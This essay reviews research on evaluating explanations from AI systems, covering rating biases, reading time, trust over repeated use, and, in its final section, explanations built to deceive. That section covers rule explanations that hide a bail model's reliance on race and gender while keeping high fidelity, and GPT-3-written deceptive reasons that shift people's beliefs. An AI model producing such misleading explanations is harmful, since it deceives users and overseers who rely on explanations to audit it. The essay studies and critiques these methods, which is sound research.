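Besides leaving out information, an explanation can misreport how the system works. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess people's ages from photographs, mostly with the help of an AI's prediction. Some participants also saw highlights on the photo that supposedly showed what the AI had used. One set of highlights came from the AI itself and tended to mark the eyes, the mouth and lines on the face. Another came from a flawed AI that the researchers had trained on photos whose backgrounds gave away the age. The third was random and marked areas around the edge of the picture. All three appeared with predictions from the same good AI, so any difference in ratings had to come from the highlights.

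| Source of the highlights | Average rating out of 7 | Average error in guessed age |
|---|---|---|
| The AI that made the prediction | 5.37 | 8.0 years |
| A different, flawed AI | 5.05 | 8.5 years |
| Random | 4.71 | 8.7 years |

People rated the explanations in the right order, but they scored even random highlights well above the middle of the scale. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, because people gave a single answer for both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A highlighted patch of wall could therefore score well for being easy to understand, even though it is not a reasonable clue to someone's age.

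Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the AI's prediction, which is really a measure of reliance. Faulty highlights did not significantly reduce reliance. One participant thought the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". However, the estimates were imprecise, and the data were compatible with random highlights moving people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the AI's, which would be a sizeable effect. The experiment gives good evidence that people can rate false explanations generously, but it does not show that false explanations have no effect on reliance.

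Another group saw no highlights, but the researchers gave the AI a name, Pat, and a picture. This group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as for people who saw the genuine highlights. Neither group did significantly better than people who saw only the prediction, whose average error was 8.4 years.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, often because people assume that a computer knows more than they do. A person with this bias may rate an explanation highly because they have already accepted the system's answer.

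In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 photos of insects and similar creatures to people who had studied entomology and to people who knew little about it. A simulated classifier named each creature and highlighted parts of the photo. It was right about 19 of the 40. Participants rated their trust after every five photos and estimated the classifier's accuracy at the end.

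The novices trusted the classifier throughout and significantly overestimated its accuracy. They also scored higher than the experienced group on Hoffman and colleagues' trust questionnaire. By contrast, participants in Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment distrusted a system that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation it gave. This is probably because most people can judge whether a tweet is offensive, while few can tell small brown butterflies apart.

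Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that the novices may have been unable to spot the errors. If so, nothing they saw gave them a reason to lower their trust, and their mistake was assuming from the start that the classifier was good. The highlights may have made that assumption easier to make. An entomologist had marked the parts of each photo that she would use to identify the creature, so the highlights looked sensible even when the classifier's answer was wrong. The study had no group without highlights, so it could not measure their effect.

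### First impressions

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Someone who first sees an AI do well may blame its later errors on bad luck, while someone who first sees it fail may dismiss its later successes.

In the insect study, half the participants saw all the classifier's correct answers first, and the other half saw all its wrong answers first. The order made no significant difference to the novices. Among people with training in entomology, those who saw the correct answers first reported significantly more trust on average, even though both groups saw the same photos, names and highlights. Of the 28 who saw the correct answers first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw the wrong answers first, only eight said their trust had risen as the classifier improved, and 11 said they had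 never trusted it. One noticed the improvement but said the early mistakes had been "too scandalous".

A later experiment used a real AI and a more open-ended task. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), participants checked whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, using an AI that searched cooking videos for particular activities. Some started with rules the AI was good at checking, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors, but they also formed a more accurate idea of what it could do. The other group underestimated the AI and made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves.

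The same order of events improved people's understanding of what the AI could do but harmed their decisions, so a single score would be good or bad depending on which of these a researcher measured. A lender testing an explanation could also get different results depending on whether its software happened to do well or badly at first on the day of the test.

### Agreement with what people already think

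Confirmation bias leads people to notice and accept information that supports what they already believe. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), people saw LIME explanations of how an AI weighed the information behind its predictions. The explanations changed how much weight people gave each piece of information themselves, but people adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias.

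The experiment was about beliefs, but the same tendency could easily affect ratings. Suppose a loan officer already thinks that self-employed people are bad risks. A letter that wrongly attributes a refusal to self-employment will seem obviously right to her, while a letter that correctly attributes it to the applicant's postcode may seem strange. If she rates both, she could rate the false one higher because it matches her opinion. She might also become more confident in that opinion and rate the next such letter even higher.

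### Simplicity, length, charts and numbers

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb instead of working through them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, suggests that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is capable, without examining what it does. People can also treat features such as brevity, length or a professional-looking chart as similar signs.

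Explanations can appeal to users because they are simple. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), cite a study by Roy and colleagues in which users preferred simple marks on an image to detailed explanations in terms of probabilities. Herman, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017), warns that asking people to evaluate explanations is risky because of their implicit biases. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) summarises her argument as a trade-off between explaining a decision faithfully and explaining it in a way that people easily understand. For example, the lender's letter that mentions only debt is easier to read than a complete one.

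Users sometimes have good reason to prefer simple explanations, because a short explanation they can use is more useful than a long one they would give up on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could better predict what a model would do when it used fewer inputs. The preference becomes a problem when researchers treat it as evidence that an explanation is correct or complete, since a simple account of a complicated system usually leaves something out. A simple account may also encourage the illusion of explanatory depth.

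In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models raised people's confidence without raising accuracy. Readers may take length as a sign of care or knowledge, but a language model can easily produce more text. However, Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which people lost trust when explanations gave too little or too much detail. Since preferences for brevity and for length can both affect ratings, a researcher cannot correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

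Technical knowledge only partly protects users from these biases. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues (2020) took the output of explanation tools at face value and were swayed by charts and familiar tools. The 2024 survey also describes an experiment in which both AI experts and novices had unwarranted faith in numbers. An expert may know that a neat bar chart can come from a poor approximation and still find the chart more convincing than a sentence with the same content.

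### Does random assignment remove bias?

One objection is that randomly assigning people to explanations already controls for these biases. Each group should contain about the same mix of generous, suspicious and impressionable people, so their biases should cancel out when researchers compare the groups.

This works for some biases but not for others. Suppose that each rating is the sum of three parts: q, the rating that an unbiased reader would give; g, how generous this person is to explanations in general; and b, the boost that this particular explanation gets from the person's biases. The difference between the average ratings of explanations A and B is then:

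(q_A − q_B) + (g_A − g_B) + (b_A − b_B)

Random assignment brings the middle term close to zero, because neither group is likely to be much more generous in its ratings than the other. It doesn't change the last term, which arises because A and B differ in something that triggers a bias.

Suppose a lender tests two refusal letters on a seven-point scale. An unbiased reader would give the short, correct letter a 5 and the long, false letter a 4. In each group, half the people add one point to anything they rate. Three-quarters are also impressed by length and add two points to any long letter.

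| | Short, correct letter | Long, false letter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from an unbiased reader | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Average effect of generosity | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average effect of length | 0 | +1.5 |
| Average rating | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Random assignment gave the two groups exactly the same mix of people, so differences in how generously people rate cancel out. The long, false letter still scores half a point higher. Testing the letters on 20,000 people instead of 200 would only make the lender more confident in the wrong conclusion. The experiment shows that something about the long letter raises ratings, but it cannot show that people rate it higher because it is a better explanation.

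The objection that random assignment cancels out user biases is most convincing for automation bias and first impressions. If every group uses the same system and sees its successes and failures in the same order, these biases may affect all the explanations about equally. They can still hide differences, since a better explanation has little room to score higher if most ratings are already near the top of the scale. But preferences for length, simplicity, charts or familiar beliefs favour some explanations over others, so random assignment doesn't remove their effect.

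A placebic explanation can help separate the effect of content on ratings from the effect of form. Eiband and colleagues recommend using one as a baseline, in addition to or instead of no explanation. Suppose the lender also tests an empty version of each letter, with the same length and layout, and an unbiased reader would rate both empty letters 2. With users' biases, the short one would average 2.5 and the long one 4.0. The correct letter scores 3 points above its empty version and the false one only 2 points above its own, which restores the right order.

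Higher trust is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as an explanation with no real content. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust rose significantly whether an explanation took the form of rules, visuals or language. All three formats had real content, so people might have responded to that content or just to getting an explanation. Users' expectations raise a similar problem. In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, a researcher named Welsch says that many studies may have favoured AI systems because they lacked placebo controls.

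Comparing an explanation with an empty version of it cannot remove a bias that depends on content. If a long letter says that self-employed people are unreliable, and readers already think so, the empty version will lack that claim and will not get the same boost in ratings. To account for this bias, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs beforehand, or compare true and false explanations that readers find equally believable.

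### When users notice a bad explanation

Users sometimes penalise explanations that make no sense. In a 2019 experiment, Nourani and colleagues showed 60 students a simulated AI that labelled photos as cats or dogs. Some students saw highlights on useful features such as ears and snouts, others on the background or nondescript patches of fur, and some saw no highlights. The AI was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Afterwards, the students estimated its accuracy and predicted whether it would be right about 50 new photos.

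The students who had seen nonsensical highlights expected the AI, at both levels of accuracy, to make more mistakes than it had made. On the prediction task, they expected significantly lower accuracy than either of the other groups did. Sensible highlights did not make people overestimate the AI's accuracy compared with no highlights. These results count against the idea that people reward an AI for anything that looks like an explanation.

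But the researchers had chosen highlights that were easy to recognise as bad. They asked 14 people to rate the highlights beforehand, and revised or dropped any that too few raters judged as intended. Like the tweet experiment, this one did not test whether people would notice a false explanation that sounds sensible.

People may also have penalised the highlights for the wrong reason. Nourani and colleagues point out that highlights can look meaningless to people and still be correct, since an AI might use the grass in the background to recognise a dog. Students who marked the AI down were judging whether it seemed to reason like a person. That is reasonable, but it would lead them to prefer an inaccurate highlight on the dog's ears to an accurate one on the grass.

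Expertise helps people judge an AI's answers more than its explanations. In the insect study, people who had studied entomology were less trusting than novices because they could see when a name was wrong. Shymanski and colleagues cite a review in which Lopes and colleagues say that satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts. But an entomologist who sees a highlighted wing can judge only whether the wing would identify the butterfly, not whether the classifier used it. In the insect study, no classifier had used any of the highlighted parts, and even the experts could not have known this from the photos.

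## Interaction time and growing familiarity as measures

Because users' biases affect their ratings, some researchers prefer to record what people do with an explanation. Interaction time is how long a person spends on an explanation or on a decision made with it. Researchers measure how long an explanation stays on screen, how many times people click to open it, or how long they take to decide. They may also use an eye tracker to measure how long people look at the explanation.

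Temporal familiarity (not a standard term) is how long or how often a person has used a system. Researchers who study it measure trust or reliance several times to see how it changes. Trust that grows as people get to know a system and its explanations can look like a sign that the explanations are good.

### What researchers record

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 studies of how people use explanations in systems such as search engines and recommenders. Few of the studies logged behaviour. Four counted clicks on explanations, and two used eye trackers to time how long people looked at them. One recorded whether people opened the explanation or skipped it, and another counted how many hints learners received before they first asked for an explanation. Many more studies asked users about their experience,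 usually satisfaction or usefulness. Zhang and colleagues warn that people's engagement with an explanation often does not match how well they do afterwards, and that earlier research has largely ignored the difference.

An earlier survey, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* by Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), lists engagement with explanations and task duration as measures of how useful explanations are. Coppers and colleagues used engagement in a study of expert translators, while three other teams used task duration or mental effort. But engagement and task duration can conflict. If a translator studies an explanation for a minute, the explanation rates higher on engagement, but it rates lower on task duration if her task takes a minute longer as a result.

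Counting clicks avoids some problems with measuring interaction time, since a click at least shows that someone wanted to see the explanation. People's clicks can also differ from what they say they want. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes research by ter Hoeve and colleagues in which most people surveyed said they would like explanations of why they were shown particular news stories. When the researchers offered such explanations in a follow-up test, people did not open them.

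Mohseni and colleagues also looked at whether people who click more understand more. In their experiments, 201 people reviewed news headlines, most with an AI assistant that judged whether each story was true and was right about 75% of the time. People who opened the assistant's predictions more often also agreed with it more often (r = .23), but they were not significantly better at guessing what it would predict (r = .10). Neither result is strong evidence. Each person made only four guesses, so luck greatly affected their scores. The agreement rate also seems to have counted only stories that people had inspected, in which case opening more predictions could have raised the rate automatically.

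### Why a longer look is not a better score

The time a user spends on an explanation does not by itself show how good the explanation is, because the same time can have good or bad causes. Suppose a loan officer spends 40 seconds on one explanation and 5 seconds on another. She may have found the first one interesting, struggled to follow it, or doubted it and checked it against the applicant's file, or it may just have been long. The second may have been very clear, or she may have skipped it or already seen dozens like it.

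Adjusting for length can reverse a result. Suppose the lender tests two letters, and applicants spend 30 seconds on letter A and 20 on letter B.

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 words | 40 words |
| Time spent | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time per word | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Time to read it once at 4 words a second | 37.5 seconds | 10 seconds |

Applicants spent more time in total on letter A but more time per word on letter B. At a reading speed of four words a second, they would not have had time to finish letter A but could have read letter B twice. This doesn't show that letter B is better, since applicants might have reread it because it was important to them or because it made no sense. Time per word also has no obvious equivalent for a bar chart.

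In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that the format of an explanation had a large effect on interaction time. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 73% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or written text.

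The researchers had planned to study trust and had assumed that people would read the explanations. In a second round of the study, they tested that assumption by hiding an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. People also spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

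The results did not support Spillner and colleagues' first explanation for this, which was that hardly anyone was taking the task seriously. The 283 participants in the analysis got 65.5% of their first choices right and 72.3% of their final ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. A short time is therefore not a reliable sign of carelessness. Harder cases may have taken longer, so the results do not show that thinking made people less accurate.

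The hidden instruction was also a harsh test because it appeared with the easiest student in the set. Everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their first choice. An explanation could therefore get more attention just because the AI contradicted people more often.

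The next table compares each format with having no explanation. The last column gives the odds that participants switched to the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with their first choice.

| Format | Time before the final choice | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times as high (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times as high |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times as high |

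People spent twice as long on text as on highlights, even though all three formats gave the same kind of information. If time measured the quality of the content, the times should have been about the same. Spillner and colleagues think the difference is mostly because text takes longer to read.

The amount of time people spent on the AI's suggestion did not significantly affect whether they switched, so the longer time spent on text is not good evidence that they thought harder about it and were persuaded by its content. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases when the AI was wrong and they were right. The format that took longest therefore persuaded them of wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Similarly, people in Marusich and colleagues' experiment took longer over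 extremely persuasive explanations without becoming more accurate.

Spillner and colleagues tested the highlights in one round and the text and bar charts in another, with a different AI, so the differences in these comparisons could come from the round or the AI as well as the format. They also chose the analysis after seeing the data, and the estimates for switching are very imprecise. For text, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 times.

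Measuring time can also miss a real difference between explanations. *X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that explains how a computer recognises people's poses and actions in photographs. Users start with a blurred photo and ask questions, such as where the person's left arm is, and the system answers by revealing small parts of the picture. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to use this system, to see highlights on the photo, or to see the computer's answers with no explanation. People who used the question-and-answer system became significantly better at predicting what the computer would recognise. The researchers also expected them to predict faster, but response times did not differ significantly.

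### Time as a cost and as a record of reading

Time is easier to interpret when researchers treat it as a burden on the user. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people needed to use different kinds of explanation. The explanations were sets of rules that a computer supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out what the computer would recommend, check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

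This design removes much of the ambiguity. People could not answer reliably without using the rules, and each question had a right answer. The researchers timed only correct answers and compared each person's times with their own average, so slow readers did not distort the results. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions and a few who had probably been distracted, since they took more than five minutes over one question. This left 367 of the 900 people recruited.

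More complex explanations generally took longer to use, but how much longer depended on the kind of complexity. Adding newly defined concepts increased response times by around 20 seconds, while making the rules longer added around 10 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made no significant difference. People were also faster when a concept was written out within the rules than when it was defined separately and given a name. An earlier set of experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), had found the same thing.

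None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably slowed down on harder explanations instead of making more mistakes. When people do this, response time can show differences in difficulty that don't appear in accuracy scores. Participants also rated the slower explanations as harder to use, but this may partly reflect their pay, since finishing sooner meant earning more per hour.

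If a loan officer handles 60 applications a day, an explanation that takes 15 seconds to use instead of 40 saves her 25 minutes a day. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan cite a study by Bunt and colleagues in which the effort of viewing explanations sometimes outweighed the benefit, as with everyday recommendations from Amazon or YouTube.

But the time an explanation takes has to be weighed against how well it works. The quickest explanation might save the loan officer 25 minutes a day but cause her to miss a bad decision that she would otherwise have caught. It might also be quick because it leaves things out, like the letter that mentions only debt. Lage and colleagues did not have this problem because their rules were, by design, all of the imaginary computer's reasoning. With a real system, researchers can fairly compare the speed of two explanations only after separately checking that both are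 correct and cover enough.

Time can also be used more modestly, to check whether people could have read an explanation at all. If an applicant closes a 150-word letter after one second, her rating is little evidence of the quality of its contents. Leaving the letter open for a minute doesn't show that she read it, since she may have been doing something else. An eye tracker is better than a clock because it can record whether she looked at the letter and at which parts, though not whether she understood them.

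### How trust changes with use

Most studies measure trust once, at the end of a session. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan argue that researchers should measure it repeatedly, because people keep learning about a system as they use it. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) did this with 15 people who used a program called AutoCoder to label passages of an interview transcript. AutoCoder suggested labels and learned from users' corrections. Some participants saw explanations of its suggestions, and others did not. During the task, which took 60 to 90 minutes, everyone rated their trust at intervals and described their thoughts aloud.

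Trust tended to rise and then return to its starting level among users who received explanations, while it fell among those who did not. The overall difference in trust between the groups was not statistically significant, and Holliday and colleagues note that a single questionnaire at the end could have led them to conclude that explanations had no effect. By the same reasoning, a single questionnaire in the middle could have made the explanations look very successful.

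People's comments suggest why their trust changed. Those who saw explanations talked mostly about how well AutoCoder was doing. One said it was "really, really getting there", but admitted to having been too optimistic when it later started making mistakes. Those without explanations complained that they could not tell how it worked. However, AutoCoder was changing during the session, so rising trust may have been a sensible response to better suggestions. Holliday and colleagues attribute the changes in trust to what people thought of AutoCoder's ability, not to how accurate it was at each point. They describe only four people in detail, chosen partly because their comments were the most revealing. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan cite the study as showing that explanations helped to maintain trust over time, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

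An average can also hide opposite changes. If half the users gain a point of trust and the other half lose a point, the average stays the same. In another study of a fake news detector, which Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan describe briefly, Mohseni and colleagues found that people's trust changed in several distinct patterns and that the explanations significantly affected these changes.

Akula and colleagues tested whether people gain more from explanations over several sessions. After each session, they measured what they call reliance in eight people, meaning how accurately people could predict what the computer would recognise, not how often they followed its advice. Reliance increased. The improvement became significant after about two and a half sessions for things the computer recognised directly, and after about four and a half for things it inferred from smaller parts or from their surroundings.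 Because the predictions had right answers, this is better evidence of learning than a measure of how often people followed advice would be. But it is weak evidence about the explanations, because Akula and colleagues describe no comparison group in this part of the study and people might have improved as much through practice alone.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva (2023) followed a larger group of 103 people for three days. Each day, participants identified the species in 25 photos with the help of an AI that explained its answers. They rated how useful the explanations were, how they felt, and how much they trusted the AI. The researchers then estimated how strongly trust was related to usefulness and to emotion.

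On the first day, a one-point difference in usefulness was associated with a difference of 2.43 in trust, in the statistical model's units. By the third day, this had fallen to 0.68. The relation between emotion and trust hardly changed, and its increase from 1.66 to 1.81 was not significant. The ratings were running averages that included earlier days, so the real change in how people responded to usefulness may have been even larger.

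In interviews, participants said they had studied the explanations on the first day to learn what the AI could and could not do. By the third day, most treated an explanation as a cue and judged it by how confident it made them feel. They also finished about four minutes faster than on the first day. Treating explanations as cues may be a reasonable way to save effort once someone knows a system well. But an experienced user's trust rating may then have little to do with what the latest explanation contains, and she could miss a change in the system that the explanation would have revealed.

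Bernardo and Seva recommend that designers of systems for long-term use concentrate on the emotional effect of explanations. This follows from their results if the aim is to keep people's trust. But the results are also a reason to be wary of long-term trust as a measure when the aim is to give people correct explanations, because a developer could raise it by making explanations more pleasant.

### Learning or habit?

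Trust can rise because people have learned that a system or its explanations are good, or just because they have got used to them. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect) and are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before (the illusory-truth effect). AI explanations are often repetitive, so both effects could plausibly apply. A loan officer who reads hundreds of letters that list self-employment as the reason for refusal may grow comfortable with the system and come to believe that self-employed people are bad risks, even if neither the system nor the repayment records support this.

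Trust can even appear to rise when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 people try a system, and 60 of them rate their trust at 5 out of 7 while the other 40 rate it at 2. The average is 3.8. If 30 of those 40 stop using the system and everyone else gives the same rating a month later, the average rises to about 4.6. Bernardo and Seva lost 20 of their original 123 participants, mainly because people did not complete all three days. They did not report whether the people who dropped out trusted the AI less than the others.

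Researchers can attribute rising trust to learning only if it rises more for better systems or better explanations. Yu and colleagues (2019) found this pattern for systems. People began with different levels of trust in a simple decision aid, but after repeated use their trust came to match its accuracy. Trust rose for systems that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. Familiarity alone would not explain why trust in some systems fell with use.

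This is good evidence that people can learn how accurate a system is, at least when they can see its mistakes. It does not show that they learn whether its explanations are correct. To test that, a lender could give two groups of loan officers the same system, with correct explanations for one group and false but equally readable ones for the other. The results might look like this, on a seven-point scale:

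| Explanations | Trust in week 1 | Trust in week 10 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| False | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Trust rose by 1.2 points with correct explanations and by a full point with false ones, so at most 0.2 of the 1.2 points can be due to correctness. The rest could come from the system's good answers, from habit, or from unhappy users leaving. A researcher who saw only the first row might credit the whole rise to the correct explanations. If trust had risen equally in both groups, the officers' ratings would show no sign that they had learned anything about correctness.

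Long use gives people a chance to notice false explanations that they could not detect at first. A loan officer sees hundreds of decisions, so if the rejection letters keep giving debt as the reason, she may eventually notice that the system approves other people with just as much debt. This is the best argument for studying familiarity, and it means short experiments may underestimate what users can find out. But she has to keep reading and comparing the explanations, and Bernardo and Seva's participants seem to have examined theirs less closely as they got used to them.

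Falling reading times don't show whether a loan officer has stopped reading the explanations, because people also read faster as they become more skilled. A lender could find out by occasionally inserting an explanation that clearly contradicts the application, such as one that cites missed payments when there were none. It should do this when the officer and the system disagree, so that the officer has a reason to read the explanation. Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction appeared where people had little reason to look. An officer who has become a faster reader should notice the contradiction, while one who has stopped reading will probably miss it.

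## Explanations designed to deceive

The biases described so far distort ratings even when everyone involved is honest. But the people who write an explanation, or build the tool that produces it, may choose the explanation to make users trust the system. If they can raise trust without improving the explanation, a high trust score could come from either a good explanation or a successful deception.

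The better deception works, the less useful trust ratings are for judging explanations. Suppose correct explanations of fair systems get an average trust rating of 5.5 out of 7. If false explanations of unfair systems also average 5.5, a regulator can't use the rating to tell them apart. If they average 3, the rating is quite informative, and deceivers have little to gain. Several experiments have tried to measure this difference in trust.

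### Lies, half-truths and accidents

Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode. The lender could lie and say she had missed a payment. Or it could list her debts and income, which the software did take into account, and leave out the postcode. Everything in that second explanation would be true, but she would still have a false belief about why she was refused.

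A lender could also mislead her by accident. If people in her postcode tend to have large debts, a tool that approximates the software with a simpler model may attribute the refusal to debt, and the lender may pass this on in good faith.

A trust questionnaire records only how the applicant reacted to the letter, so the lender's intentions make no difference to it, though they matter for deciding whom to blame. Whether she can discover that the letter is misleading depends more on how it misleads her. She can check an invented missed payment against her bank statements, but an omission is harder to notice because nothing in the letter is false.

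### Hiding a feature behind others

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how far a misleading explanation can raise the trust of people who know the subject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 details about a defendant a computer should use to help judges make bail decisions. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two details the students most wanted it to use. Its predictions were correct 83% of the time.

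The researchers explained this system with short sets of if-then rules. A computer searched for simple rules that gave the same predictions as the system, but they controlled which details the rules could mention. Each of 41 students saw either the system's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the system's predictions | Students who trusted the system |
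|---|---|---|
| The system's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted details | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four details | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted details | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The gap between explanations that included race and gender and those that didn't is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance. The students' comments also suggest that these two features determined their answers.

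Students who saw race and gender in the rules nearly always rejected the system, so the students were not being careless. Most of the other students trusted it, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The misleading rules could match the system so closely because they used details that were correlated with race and gender. If everyone in one postcode belonged to the same ethnic group, and nobody elsewhere did, refusing everyone in the postcode and refusing everyone in the group would produce identical decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches the system perfectly can mislead. Suppose two details, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The system answers yes when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation is that it answers yes when x₁ is at least 0. The explanation predicts every answer correctly,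 but it names a detail that the system never uses.

Researchers also call this kind of agreement fidelity, but it is not the same as correctness. A developer could truthfully advertise the last explanation in the table as having 98.2% fidelity. Checking an explanation against a system's outputs therefore does not rule out this kind of deception.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect either. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that users trust a system if its explanation mentions the right details and disagrees with the system in no more than a certain share of cases, ε₊. They show that a misleading explanation will pass this test if:

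L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the system. ε_R is how often the system disagrees with the best substitute that ignores the prohibited details. ε_A is the extra disagreement from keeping those details out of an explanation of the substitute. If L is 1%, ε_R is 1.5% and ε_A is 0.5%, the total is 4.5%. Users satisfied with 95% agreement could then trust a system they would reject if they saw how it worked.

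Six other students could ask for different explanations of the system, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the system. This suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions, although the sample was very small and the tool's answers were accurate.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

The explanations in the bail experiment were false about the system. Other studies have tested explanations that make false claims about the world to defend a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right. The other 30 were wrong and came with explanations meant to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said they had based the rating on the explanation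 about 65% of the time.

| What people said they used | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who said they had judged by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that they couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, because the comparison sorts ratings by what people said afterwards. Someone who noticed a mistake in an explanation because they knew the subject might give a rating of 2 and say they had used their own knowledge. That rating would then count in the second row, leaving the first row with more of the cases where nobody noticed anything wrong. When Fan and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones on a seven-point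 scale, which is a small difference but shows that people were not completely fooled.

They resisted much better on some questions than on others.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions in any subject | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
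| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

Trust was more than a point higher for right answers than for wrong ones on easy questions, and in mathematics and law. It was higher for wrong answers on hard questions, and in medicine and business. A researcher who used trust to choose between explanations in medicine or business would tend to choose the explanations for wrong answers. These reversals are less certain than they look because the main analysis treated all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave 40 of them.

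Fan and colleagues did not include any wrong answers without explanations, so their results don't show how much trust the explanations added. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Their 589 participants rated how true various statements were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. The feedback was a verdict of true or false, sometimes deliberately wrong, and for some participants it also included a reason written by OpenAI's GPT-3.

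A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72, both smaller effects than those of the verdict alone.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This does not necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive than the truth. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a deceptive explanation has more room to change the rating. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

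When the reason given for believing a false headline did not support it, people believed the headline 0.35 points less than when the logic was valid. This drop was about as large as the amount the reasons had added to belief on average. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference. Readers can therefore catch some deceptive explanations by checking whether the conclusion follows, but a valid argument from a false premise will pass that check.

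Danry and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Those who trusted it more were more easily misled by verdicts given without an explanation, but the extra effect of a deceptive explanation was not significantly larger for them. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been little help in identifying the people misled by the explanations.

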